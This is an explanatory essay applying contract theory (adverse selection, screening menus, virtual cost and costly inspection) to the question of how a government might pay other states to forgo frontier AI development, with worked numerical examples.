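# Screening Menus and Adverse Selection in Paying States to Forgo Frontier AI

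## What does a government offering to pay for AI restraint not know?

A government worried about the race to build ever more powerful AI could offer other states money, technology or some other benefit to give up some or all of their work on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. It could do this alone or at the head of a coalition. The government making the offer, the *payer*, would find it hard to decide how much to offer because it does not know how far another state's programme could get or what success would be worth to that state. The other state roughly knows both, but the payer can't rely on what it says, because a state with hardly any programme has good reason to describe a formidable one.

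Economists call this asymmetric information and have worked on it since the 1970s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave its economics prize to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz for that work. As examples, it gave borrowers, who know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and people buying insurance, who know more than the insurer about their risk of an accident. Contract theory, the branch of economics that developed around such cases, studies what the less informed side should offer.

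### Why pay, and for what

The usual argument for paying starts from the incentive to race. The first state to a new system may gain markets and geopolitical leverage, so states may run risks to get there that are bad for everyone, themselves included. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this incentive. A leading state commits to sharing part of its financial windfall or some useful technologies. If the promise is credible, the recipient may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering an uncertain winner-takes-all contest. The benefit could be computing power and other resources for development, access to finished AI systems, or money. But the paper points to models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the leader's advantage and so tempts the state that is behind into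 a race it would otherwise have avoided. It is simplest to think of the payment as money.

States well behind the leaders matter too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, while some states outside the agreement keep much less, but not negligible, capability. Finke's representative example of a reason for a signatory to withdraw is an outsider obtaining enough chips for a training run at the cap. The fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, so the signatories might have little warning. One way to protect the agreement would be to pay that outsider for restraint beforehand.

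A state that accepts the offer gives up the benefits it expected from its AI programme. Some are economic; Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise growth substantially and for a long time. Another is the advantage of being first, which RAND, the American policy research organisation, weighs in a model against perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts and conflict between great powers. A third is independence. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic gave institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model, Mythos, and how the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access less than two weeks later, in June 2026. Washington later lifted the restriction. A government that saw this may well value having its own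 model more.

These stakes differ greatly from state to state. Dennis and colleagues count mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states as of January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, from November 2026, describes governments with high public debt and little room in their budgets for costly AI industrial policy. Such a government gives up almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, because it would not have trained one anyway.

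### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of any government paying another for this kind of restraint. Governments do discuss guardrails and, more tentatively, *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of frontier development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US to keep slowing China through chip restrictions but also wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation, and that China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping deal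 to slow AI looked unlikely but saw more of an opening for narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

The cooperation that followed was fairly narrow. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

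The American debate about China concerns pressure and trade more than compensation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, presents a choice between strictly enforcing chip controls and a more transactional approach, in which Chinese firms rent American computing power through US cloud companies. Neither option involves paying China to stop. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Dennis and colleagues mention some international funding, including an American pledge of $100 million for AI access and capacity in developing countries and a Chinese commitment to support AI infrastructure there. Because this money is meant to expand AI, a government that pays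 others for restraint is, for now, hypothetical.

### Why the payer cannot take a state's word

If the payer asked each state what its programme was worth and paid accordingly, every state would name the highest figure it thought the payer might believe. A state with poor prospects could make that claim as easily as a state with good ones, so the payer would learn nothing from it.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made a similar point about war. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it, so two states can miss a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this to the race for superintelligent AI, though it puts more weight on Fearon's other explanation, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain.

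A payer can check what a state tells it by counting data centres, following chip shipments and testing whatever models the state releases. This narrows the payer's uncertainty, probably by a lot in some cases, but even computing power, the easiest ingredient to count, is hard to estimate. Rhodium Group describes smuggled chips and Chinese developers renting American computing power in data centres overseas. It estimates that, if the US enforces its controls strictly, the American lead over China in computing power by 2030 will be between 5 and 17 times, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. Beijing can't be sure of that figure either, but it presumably knows more about its own chip factories than Washington does, and the theory needs only a gap of that sort, not a state with perfect knowledge of itself. Counting chips also can't show how much a government thinks winning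 would be worth.

A state may instead understate its AI capabilities if it expects that looking dangerous would bring sanctions or tighter export controls. When a state is offered payment and faces no such threat, exaggeration is the bigger worry.

### The terms of the problem

Contract theorists call the private fact about the other side its *type*. Here the type is a state's capability, and with it the state's *reservation value*: what it expects to gain from continuing its programme, and so the least it will accept to stop. Real states would spread over a whole range, but two types are enough to show the difficulty. A *capable state* has a real prospect of frontier AI and a high reservation value. A *weak state* has little prospect and a low one, and it *bluffs* when it claims to be capable. (In these terms a threat like the one Goldstein and Salib recommend works by lowering the reservation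 value, because a programme under pressure is worth less to continue.)

*Adverse selection* is the loss that arises when an offer attracts the parties the payer least wants at that price. In Akerlof's example, used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the cars left on the market are worse than the average the buyers had in mind. Similarly, if a government offers a middling price for AI restraint, states with little to give up could accept it while the states that worried the government in the first place refuse.

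To be exact about when a state accepts, let a contract consist of a share *s* of the programme, from 0 (nothing given up) to 1 (all of it), and a payment *T*. The simplest assumption is that giving up a share *s* costs a state with reservation value *v* the amount *v* × *s*. The state's gain from the contract is then *T* − *vs*, and two conditions govern what it does:

- The *participation constraint* requires *T* − *vs* ≥ 0. The state must gain at least as much from the contract as from refusing.
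- The *incentive constraint* requires *T* − *vs* ≥ *T*′ − *vs*′, where *s*′ and *T*′ are the terms of a contract meant for another type. The state must do no better by taking those terms instead.

A payer that knew every state's type could ignore the incentive constraint, because it could refuse to offer a weak state the terms meant for a capable one. When types are private, the payer usually has to give some states more than their reservation value, and the excess is called their *information rent*. An outcome is *pooling* if the types choose the same contract and *separating* if they choose different ones.

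Private information can be revealed in two ways, depending on who moves first. In *signalling*, the informed side acts before any offer. In Spence's example, a worker gets a degree partly to show employers an ability they cannot see, which works only if the degree is harder for less able workers to get. A state might likewise train and release an impressive model before negotiations open, but it would then have built some of what the payer hoped to prevent. In *screening*, the uninformed side moves first and designs the choices, as an insurer does when it offers a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with a small deductible, and lets customers sort themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) notes that James Mirrlees and William Vickrey won the 1996 economics prize for related work on incentives, which they applied to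 income tax and auctions. A tax authority cannot see what people are able to earn, so it sets a schedule and lets them choose how much to earn under it. A payer that offers states a choice of contracts is doing much the same.

Hidden type is also a separate problem from hidden cheating. If a state signs a contract and then secretly trains a large model, economists call the problem moral hazard, because it concerns conduct after signature. Most discussion of how to verify an AI agreement is about catching this kind of cheating. Adverse selection is already present when the parties sign. The payer is paying to prevent frontier training that would otherwise happen. Even if inspection made it certain that no frontier training was taking place, it would not know whether any would have taken place without the payment.

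### A running example

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and are not estimates for any real state. The payer faces one state and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the state is capable. Restraint by a weak state is worth a little to the payer, since even a state far behind might one day acquire the chips.

| | Capable state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, as the payer sees it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
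| Reservation value | 10 | 2 |
| Worth of full restraint to the payer | 20 | 3 |
| Payer's gain if it pays exactly the reservation value | 10 | 1 |

Suppose first that the payer knows the state's type and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for full restraint, which the state accepts whenever it covers the state's reservation value. The payer pays a capable state 10 and gains 10, or pays a weak state 2 and gains 1. Its average gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. Both bargains are worth making, and the state earns no information rent in either.

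If the payer can't observe a state's type and offers 10 to capable states and 2 to weak ones, a weak state will claim to be capable and come out 8 ahead. The incentive constraint fails, so the payer is in effect offering 10 to every state, and both types accept. The restraint it gets is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1 on average, so it loses 1.9. The whole difference from the full-information case is information rent. The weak state's rent of 8, paid with probability 0.7, costs the payer 5.6 on average, which turns the full-information gain of 3.7 into a loss of 1.9.

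The payer can instead offer 2 to everyone. A weak state accepts, a capable one refuses, and the average gain is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. No other single price does better. A price between 2 and 10 pays a weak state more without persuading a capable one to accept, and a price above 10 costs more than 10 without changing who accepts.

This result depends on the 0.3 chance that the state is capable. If that chance were above 7/17, about 0.41, a price of 10 would at least break even, and above 4/9, about 0.44, it would beat a price of 2. A payer fairly confident that it is dealing with a real programme should therefore offer 10 and accept that it will sometimes pay a bluffing state. At 0.3, the best single price is 2, which the capable state refuses, so the payer misses out on 3.0 of the 3.7 it could have gained with full information. A better-designed offer would have to recover some of that 3.0.

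## Can a choice of contracts separate capable states from weak ones?

The payer in the running example gains 0.7 on average with the best single price, compared with 3.7 if it knew which kind of state it faced. It could instead let the state choose between two contracts, for example a large payment for giving up the whole programme and a small one for giving up part of it. Suppose for now that the payer can vary only the payment and the share of the programme given up, and cannot inspect anything.

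### Why it is enough to look at menus

By a result called the *revelation principle*, a menu with one contract for each type serves the payer at least as well as any more elaborate procedure. Such procedures include holding several rounds of talks, asking for documents, and starting with a low offer and raising it if the state refuses.

Under any procedure, a capable state and a weak state will each behave in the way that suits them best, and each will end up with some share and some payment. Suppose the payer instead offers those two outcomes as a menu. The weak state could have had the capable state's outcome under the procedure by behaving as a capable state would, and it preferred not to, so it won't pick that outcome from the menu either. The same reasoning applies to the capable state, so the menu achieves whatever the procedure would have achieved.

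The payer still has to give states what they could have gained by lying. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, gives the example of a tax office that cannot catch people who earn $70,000 and report $50,000. If it charged both incomes the same tax, it would collect as much as before and nobody would have a reason to lie, but only because people who earn $70,000 would now openly get the lower tax they used to get by lying. Rasmusen adds that the principle depends heavily on the payer being unable to breach its contract. This matters when deals come up for renewal, because a state that expects the payer to use its earlier choice against it has a reason to choose differently in the first place.

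### Four constraints, two of which bind

Let the contract meant for a capable state consist of a share *s* and a payment *T*, and the contract meant for a weak state of a share *s*′ and a payment *T*′. With reservation values of 10 and 2, a menu that both types accept and that neither type misuses has to satisfy four conditions:

- The capable state accepts its contract: *T* − 10*s* ≥ 0.
- The weak state accepts its contract: *T*′ − 2*s*′ ≥ 0.
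- The capable state does not prefer the weak state's contract: *T* − 10*s* ≥ *T*′ − 10*s*′.
- The weak state does not bluff: *T*′ − 2*s*′ ≥ *T* − 2*s*.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a draft textbook, solve the same problem for a buyer facing a supplier whose unit cost may be high or low. The capable state corresponds to their high-cost supplier, because restraint is what it supplies and restraint is expensive for it. (They call the low-cost supplier "efficient", which here means the weak state.)

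A weak state that takes the capable state's contract gains *T* − 2*s*, which is 8*s* more than the capable state's gain of *T* − 10*s*. The capable state's gain must be at least zero, so a weak state can always get at least 8*s* by bluffing. The weak state's own contract must give it at least as much as bluffing would, so it will accept, and the payer can ignore its participation constraint.

The payer also has no reason to leave the capable state a surplus. If *T* were more than 10*s*, the payer could cut both payments by the same small amount and neither type would change its choice. Nor should it pay a weak state more than it takes to stop the bluff. Both conditions therefore hold with equality, or *bind*:

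*T* = 10*s* and *T*′ = 2*s*′ + 8*s*.

The capable state gets its reservation value, and the weak state gets an information rent of 8*s*. This rent depends on how much restraint the payer buys from the capable state, not on how much the weak state gives up. The remaining condition, that the capable state does not prefer the weak state's contract, then holds whenever *s*′ is at least as large as *s*.

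### When the payer should buy the capable state's restraint

Write *p* for the chance that the state is capable. Full restraint is worth 20 to the payer if the state is capable and 3 if it is weak, so the payer's average gain is

*p*(20*s* − 10*s*) + (1 − *p*)(3*s*′ − 2*s*′ − 8*s*).

Restraint by a weak state brings in 3 and costs 2, so the payer should buy all of it and set *s*′ to 1. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 brings the payer a net 10 if the state is capable, but costs it 8 in extra rent if the state is weak. Collecting terms and dividing by *p* gives the rule. The payer should buy the capable state's restraint only if

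20 > 10 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × 8.

The right-hand side is the *virtual cost* of the capable state's restraint, a term that Laffont and Martimort credit to the economist Roger Myerson. It is the 10 that the capable state gives up, plus the rent that the purchase gives weak states, weighted by the odds that the state is weak.

| Chance that the state is capable | Virtual cost of its restraint | Best offer for full restraint | Payer's average gain |
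|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 13.4 | 10 | 4.9 |

At 0.3, the virtual cost is well above 20, so the best menu offers the capable state nothing. It is the same as the best single price and recovers none of the 3.0 the payer was missing. Buying half of the capable state's programme doesn't help. The payer would pay a capable state 5 for it and would have to pay a weak state 6 for full restraint to keep it from bluffing, for an average loss of 0.6. A lottery that gives the capable state the full contract half the time produces the same average loss.

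The virtual cost equals 20 at *p* = 4/9, which is also where a single price of 10 starts to do better than a price of 2. When *p* is higher, both contracts in the best menu are for full restraint and pay 10. So in this example the best menu always amounts to the better of those two single prices.

The low price does separate the types in a sense, because a capable state identifies itself by refusing, but the payer has bought no restraint from that state. The payer would then want to raise its offer to 10, and a weak state that expected this would refuse the 2 as well. Excluding the capable state is therefore the best policy only for a payer that can commit to forgoing a bargain worth 10 to it. It seems doubtful that a government could do this with the state that worries it most.

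Laffont and Martimort call this kind of exclusion shut-down, and it can also arise in schemes without payments. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find that excluding firms with higher costs can be optimal even when the regulator can neither pay nor charge the firm.

The rule above assumes that the payer counts all rent as a loss. If the weak state is also poor, the payer may regard part of the rent as aid. In Laffont and Martimort's treatment of regulation, the surcharge shrinks in proportion to the weight the regulator gives the firm's profit. A payer that counted half of any rent as a benefit would face a surcharge of 9.3 instead of 18.7 at *p* = 0.3. The virtual cost would then be 19.3, and offering 10 to everyone would barely be worthwhile.

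### Signing before the state knows its type

The payer also does much better if it can sign a contract before the state learns its own type. At *p* = 0.3, a state that does not yet know whether it will be capable expects its programme to be worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so it should accept 4.4 for full restraint. The payer gets restraint worth 8.1 on average and gains 3.7, the same as if it could see the state's type. Laffont and Martimort show that such early contracts usually eliminate the payer's loss from private information when the agent does not mind risk.

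But a state that turns out to be capable has then sold something worth 10 to it for 4.4. Laffont and Martimort point out that the arrangement needs a court that can hold the agent to a losing contract, and no court can do that to a state. A government that dislikes risk would also want a premium for signing. States that already have AI programmes presumably know a good deal about them. So early signing looks most useful for states that have not yet decided whether to start a programme, and then mainly if the contract pays out gradually, so that a state that leaves loses the remaining payments.

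### A whole range of states

The surcharge takes a more general form when there are many types instead of two. Let *F*(*v*) be the chance that a state's reservation value is *v* or less, and let *f*(*v*) be the density at *v*, which measures how common states with that value are. A contract now specifies a share *s*(*v*) for each *v*.

The state with the highest reservation value earns no rent. Every other state could claim a value slightly above its own, so the payer must give it enough rent to make that unprofitable. The rent grows at each step down the range by the share the payer buys at that step, so a state's total rent is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the shares bought from all states with higher values.

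Now suppose the payer buys a little more restraint from states with value *v*. It pays those states *v* per unit. It also has to pay a little more rent to every state with a lower value, and there are *F*(*v*) of these for every *f*(*v*) states that supply the extra restraint. The virtual cost is therefore

*v* + *F*(*v*)/*f*(*v*).

The payer buys the efficient amount of restraint from the weakest state, because *F* is zero at the bottom of the range and so there is no surcharge. It buys from every other state as though restraint cost more than it does.

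Suppose reservation values are uniformly distributed from 2 to 10, and restraint by any state is worth 12 to the payer. Every deal is worth making, since 12 exceeds every reservation value. But *F*(*v*)/*f*(*v*) is *v* − 2, so the virtual cost is 2*v* − 2, which reaches 12 when *v* is 7. The payer should offer 7 for full restraint, which the most capable three-eighths of states will refuse. Its average gain is 3.1, compared with 2 if it offers 10 and every state accepts.

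The best-known early use of this reasoning is in regulating monopolies. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator that doesn't know a firm's costs and sets prices and subsidies according to the costs the firm reports. In Laffont and Martimort's version of such a problem, the price of a high-cost firm's output equals the firm's virtual cost, which is higher than its true cost. Customers then buy less from a high-cost firm, so a low-cost firm gains less by imitating one.

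The payer can apply the formula state by state only if virtual cost rises steadily with *v*, which it does for most of the single-peaked distributions that economists use. Otherwise, the payer may have to offer the same contract to a range of types.

### Partial restraint

We have assumed so far that giving up half a programme costs a state half as much as giving up all of it. This is why the payer always wanted a state to give up either all of its programme or none of it. In practice, the first part of a programme might cost much less to give up than the last, if a government can start by dropping its least promising projects.

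To see what difference this makes, let the cost of giving up a share *s* be *v* × *s*² instead of *v* × *s*. Full restraint still costs a capable state 10 and a weak state 2, but the first tenth of the programme now costs a capable state only 0.1. Everything else stays as in the running example, with *p* = 0.3. A weak state that bluffs now earns a rent of 8*s*², which is tiny when *s* is small. The payer's gain from including the capable state is

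0.3 × (20*s* − 10*s*²) − 0.7 × 8*s*² = 6*s* − 8.6*s*²,

which is largest when *s* is about 0.35. The best menu asks a capable state to give up about 35% of its programme for a payment of 1.2, and a weak state to give up 75% for a payment of 2.1. The payer gains 1.83 on average, compared with 0.79 if it leaves the capable state out and 3.79 if it can see the state's type.

This is a real menu, since each type gets different terms and both take part. The payer buys much less of a capable state's programme than it would with full information, when it would have bought the whole programme. This matches the pattern in Laffont and Martimort's general result, in which the low-cost type does the efficient amount and earns a rent, while the high-cost type does less than the efficient amount and earns none. The result relies on the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which here means that a state with more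 to lose from giving up its whole programme also loses more from giving up each further slice of it.

Laffont and Martimort note that even when costs are smooth, exclusion returns if taking part has a fixed cost. A government might well face such a cost in the form of political damage at home from signing any such agreement.

A more serious worry is that partial restraint may be worth little to the payer. The calculation assumed that 35% of a capable state's restraint is worth 35% as much as all of it. But if a state can give up a third of its chips and still train a frontier model only slightly later, a third of its restraint may be worth almost nothing. Finke's example of an outsider with enough chips for a training run at the treaty's cap is similar, because the signatories care whether the outsider can reach the cap. In such cases the payer must again choose between buying full restraint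 and buying none, and at *p* = 0.3 it buys none. Partial restraint helps most where danger grows roughly in proportion to the size of a programme, and it isn't clear how often that is true of frontier AI.

### Why the capable state never gives up more

In the menu just described, the weak state gives up more than twice as large a share of its programme as the capable state does. A payer worried about frontier AI would prefer the capable state to give up the larger share, but it can't arrange that.

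To see why, go back to proportional costs and add the two incentive constraints together:

(*T* − 10*s*) + (*T*′ − 2*s*′) ≥ (*T*′ − 10*s*′) + (*T* − 2*s*).

Both payments appear on both sides and cancel, leaving 8*s*′ ≥ 8*s*, so *s*′ is at least as large as *s*. This doesn't depend on the payer's goals, budget or beliefs about the state. Any payment large enough to persuade a capable state to give up more of its programme is more than large enough to persuade a weak one.

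Suppose restraint by a weak state is worth nothing to the payer, because that state would never have built anything dangerous. The payer would like to buy all of a capable state's programme and none of a weak state's, but it can't. Its best option is to offer both types the same contract or to offer nothing. Paying 10 to either type yields an average benefit of 20*p*, so the offer makes sense only if the state is more likely than not to be capable. A menu would not help the payer, because no choice the state might make from it could improve the terms.

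Laffont and Martimort call this *non-responsiveness* and credit it to Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*. Their example is a public firm whose workers run it to maximise income per head. A planner would like more productive firms to take on more workers. But a more productive firm has more income per head to dilute by hiring, and under conditions that Guesnerie and Laffont consider reasonable, the planner can only get truthful reports if employment *falls* as productivity rises. These requirements conflict, so the best scheme assigns every firm the same number of workers, which is what the planner would have done with no information from the firm.

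The conflict is arguably even sharper with AI restraint, because the more capable a state is, the more its restraint is worth to the payer and the more the state gives up. The payer can resolve this conflict only by adding a term that is harder for a weak state to meet than for a capable one. Inspection is the main candidate, since a state with no frontier programme may find it hard to convince inspectors that it has one.

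### When the payer loses money at every price

The link between what restraint costs a state and what it is worth to the payer can limit the menu or, worse, leave the payer with no profitable offer, even though every bargain would create a gain. The classic example is from Akerlof's 1970 work on used cars, where buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner.

In the case of restraint, suppose states' reservation values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and a state's restraint is worth 1.5 times its reservation value to the payer. If the payer offers 6, states with values up to 6 accept. Their average value is 3, so their restraint is worth 4.5 on average, and the payer loses an average of 1.5 per contract. If it raises the offer to 8, it attracts more capable states but also pays more to all the others. The average value rises to 4 and the average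 worth of restraint to 6, so the payer loses 2 per contract. At any price *P* up to 10, restraint is worth 0.75*P* on average, so the payer loses a quarter of what it spends. Above 10, it loses a larger share.

A menu doesn't help the payer. When values are spread evenly from 0, *F*(*v*)/*f*(*v*) equals *v*, so the virtual cost of restraint, *v* + *F*(*v*)/*f*(*v*), is 2*v*. Restraint is worth only 1.5*v* to the payer, so the payer should buy none from any state, whatever combination of shares and payments it could offer.

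In 1985, William Samuelson and Max Bazerman tested how people bid for a company whose value only its owner knew. Its value to the owner was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it was worth 50% more to the participant, who had to make a single bid. The owner accepts only when the company is worth less than the bid, so a bid of 60 buys companies worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the bidder. The best bid is therefore zero, but most participants bid more, commonly between 50 and 75. They probably reason that the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer, so a price in between should suit both. A government that bases its offer on the average state's programme would make the same mistake of ignoring which states would accept.

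This result depends on the numbers, and either of two changes would let the payer come out ahead. The first is a larger benefit from restraint. If restraint is worth three times the state's reservation value instead of 1.5 times, a price of 10 attracts every state and buys restraint worth 15 on average. People who think frontier AI could be catastrophic would presumably put the multiple much higher for a state close to the frontier. The second is better information about which states are weak. If the payer can rule out every state with a value below 6, then even at a multiple of 1.5 it can offer 10, get restraint worth 12 on average and gain 2. In this case the payer only needs to rule out the obviously weak states, not measure each state's capability exactly, and it might well be able to do that by counting chips and data centres.

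### How many contracts a menu needs

When states' reservation values vary continuously, the best menu can contain a different contract for every possible value, and no government would want to negotiate that many. Economists have studied how much a buyer loses by offering a short menu instead mostly in procurement, where the buyer pays a supplier whose costs it does not know in advance but whose final costs it can observe.

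Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, considers a menu of two contracts. One pays a fixed price, so the supplier keeps whatever it saves. The other reimburses the supplier's exact costs, so the supplier earns no rent but has no reason to save. Low-cost suppliers choose the fixed price and high-cost ones choose reimbursement. If all cost levels are equally likely, this menu achieves at least three-quarters of what the best menu with any number of contracts would gain over reimbursement alone.

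Rogerson's menu does less well when high costs are likely. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, calculate the same fraction for a family of cost distributions. In one case, where possible costs range widely and most suppliers are near the top of the range, the menu achieves less than 20% of the possible gain. A fixed price high enough to attract these suppliers would give any low-cost supplier a large rent. Chu and Sappington then replace the fixed price with a contract under which the buyer pays a lump sum plus a set fraction of the supplier's costs. The new menu still has two contracts, but it achieves more than 80% of the possible gain in the same case and more than 73% for every distribution in the family.

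A short menu may also suit a payer that knows too little to calculate the best one. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, finds that a simple menu keeps a buyer's worst-case expected payment low when the buyer doesn't know the supplier's preferences.

Offering a second contract sometimes adds little. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, Brown and Sappington (2018) study how to reward electricity distribution companies for keeping down the cost of certain energy projects, and find that letting a company choose among several schemes typically brings minimal gains. In *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) identify conditions under which a single contract is the best possible mechanism when both the agent's type and its conduct are hidden.

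These percentages don't carry over directly to AI restraint. A procurement officer sees the supplier's final costs, whereas the payer never learns what restraint cost the state. But it is possible to do the same calculation for a menu of shares and payments. Let reservation values lie anywhere from 2 to 10 with equal chance, let the cost of giving up a share *s* be *v* × *s*² as before, and let restraint be worth 4*s* to the payer. The best menus of each length do as follows:

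| Number of contracts | Payer's average gain | Share of the unlimited menu's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | 100% |

Under the two-contract menu, states with values up to 4 would give up half of their programmes, and the rest would give up a sixth. A third contract adds very little. Different numbers would change the percentages, but the first two or three contracts would probably still provide most of the benefit. A payer that could see each state's type would gain 0.80 here. Even an unlimited menu falls 0.25 short of that, whereas the payer loses only 0.05 by stopping at two contracts. The payer would therefore do better to spend its effort on finding out which states are weak than on adding contracts.

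## What do inspection terms add to payment terms?

In the running example, the rent that keeps a weak state from bluffing is so large that the payer does best to leave capable states out. Inspection gives the payer another way to deter bluffing, because a weak state that claims to have a frontier programme would have to show it to the inspectors.

Suppose the payer offers two contracts, both for full restraint. One pays well, but the state must first pass a demanding check that its programme is real. The other pays little and requires only a light check, since few states would understate their capability to receive less money, though a capable state with something to hide might.

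### The running example with a check

Let *a* be the chance that the demanding check exposes a false claim. An exposed state receives nothing and keeps its programme, while a capable state always passes. The payer spends *a* on the check. A capable state loses 2*a* because inspectors learn some of its secrets, but a weak state loses nothing because it has no frontier secrets. For example, the check could be a perfect inspection that takes place with probability *a*, in which the payer spends 1 and a capable state loses 2.

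The payer has to refund the capable state for its lost secrets, so the high payment is 10 + 2*a*. A weak state that bluffs successfully collects this and gives up a programme worth 2, for a gain of 8 + 2*a*. It succeeds with probability 1 − *a*, so on average a bluff yields

(1 − *a*)(8 + 2*a*).

The low-pay contract must leave a weak state at least that much. The payer's average gain is then

0.3(10 − 3*a*) + 0.7(1 − (1 − *a*)(8 + 2*a*)) = −1.9 + 3.3*a* + 1.4*a*².

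| Chance of exposing a bluff | High payment | Low payment | Payer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 2.8 |

With no check, the payer again pays every state 10 and loses 1.9. The check has to expose about 62% of bluffs before the menu beats simply offering 2 to every state, which gains 0.7. A perfect check removes the rent, but the payer still gains 0.9 less than the 3.7 it would gain if it knew each state's type, because it spends 3 on inspecting and refunding each capable state. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 adds 2.0 to the payer's gain, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 2.7, so the payer should either inspect thoroughly or not inspect at all.

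### Whom to inspect

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) started the theory of costly checks. In its model, two people want to share a risk, but only one sees the outcome, and the other can learn it only at a cost. If they must fix in advance which reports lead to a check, the best contract requires a check only when the informed person reports a bad outcome. For all other outcomes, that person pays a fixed amount. Townsend compares this to a bond, where outsiders examine a firm's books only if it says it can't pay.

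Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984) applies the idea to a regulated monopoly, which wants to exaggerate its costs much as a weak state wants to exaggerate its programme. The regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund to customers if the audit contradicts the report. In an important case, they find that the regulator can set the price without considering the audit that may follow. The payer can't set its payment without considering inspection, because it has to compensate a capable state for the inspection itself.

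If the menu works, every state that volunteers for the demanding check is telling the truth. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, find the same pattern in a model of group decisions, where the principal only ever checks honest people. Inspectors of AI programmes would then never catch anybody, and a finance ministry might question paying for them. The payer would also be tempted to skip the inspection once a state had asked for it, because it could already be fairly sure that the state was telling the truth. If weak states expected this, they would start to bluff. So the payer needs to commit to inspections in advance, perhaps by handing them to a body that it can't easily call off.

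Some benefits are hard to divide or price, such as a single place in a joint AI project. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal that has one such prize and wants to give it where it does the most good. The principal can check claims but can't use money. The best procedure names a favoured candidate and a threshold. If nobody else claims a value above the threshold, net of the cost of checking it, the favoured candidate gets the prize without a check. Otherwise the principal checks whoever makes the highest claim and awards the prize only if the claim holds up. A candidate is more likely to be favoured if it is expensive to check or likely to be valuable. The payer would therefore choose a default recipient whose programme is probably important and hard to inspect, and other states would have to prove that they matter more.

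A payer might also have too few inspectors. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) gives the example of a regulator that hands out free carbon permits and can audit only some firms. Any firm can take a basic permit without an audit. A firm can ask for more, but larger requests are more likely to be audited. An honest firm gets everything it asked for if it is audited and less if it isn't, so it prefers to be audited. A firm that lies and is audited gets nothing.

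### Deposits and rewards

In the example so far, an exposed bluffer loses only the payment it hoped for. Suppose every state choosing the demanding check must also put down a deposit of 8, which it forfeits if it fails. A bluff then yields (1 − *a*)(8 + 2*a*) − 8*a*, which falls to zero when *a* is about 0.53. Since weak states then gain nothing by bluffing, the payer owes them no rent. The payer also needs a check only about half as strong as before, and its average gain rises to about 3.2.

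| Deposit | Share of bluffs the check must expose | Payer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 72 | 10% | 3.6 |

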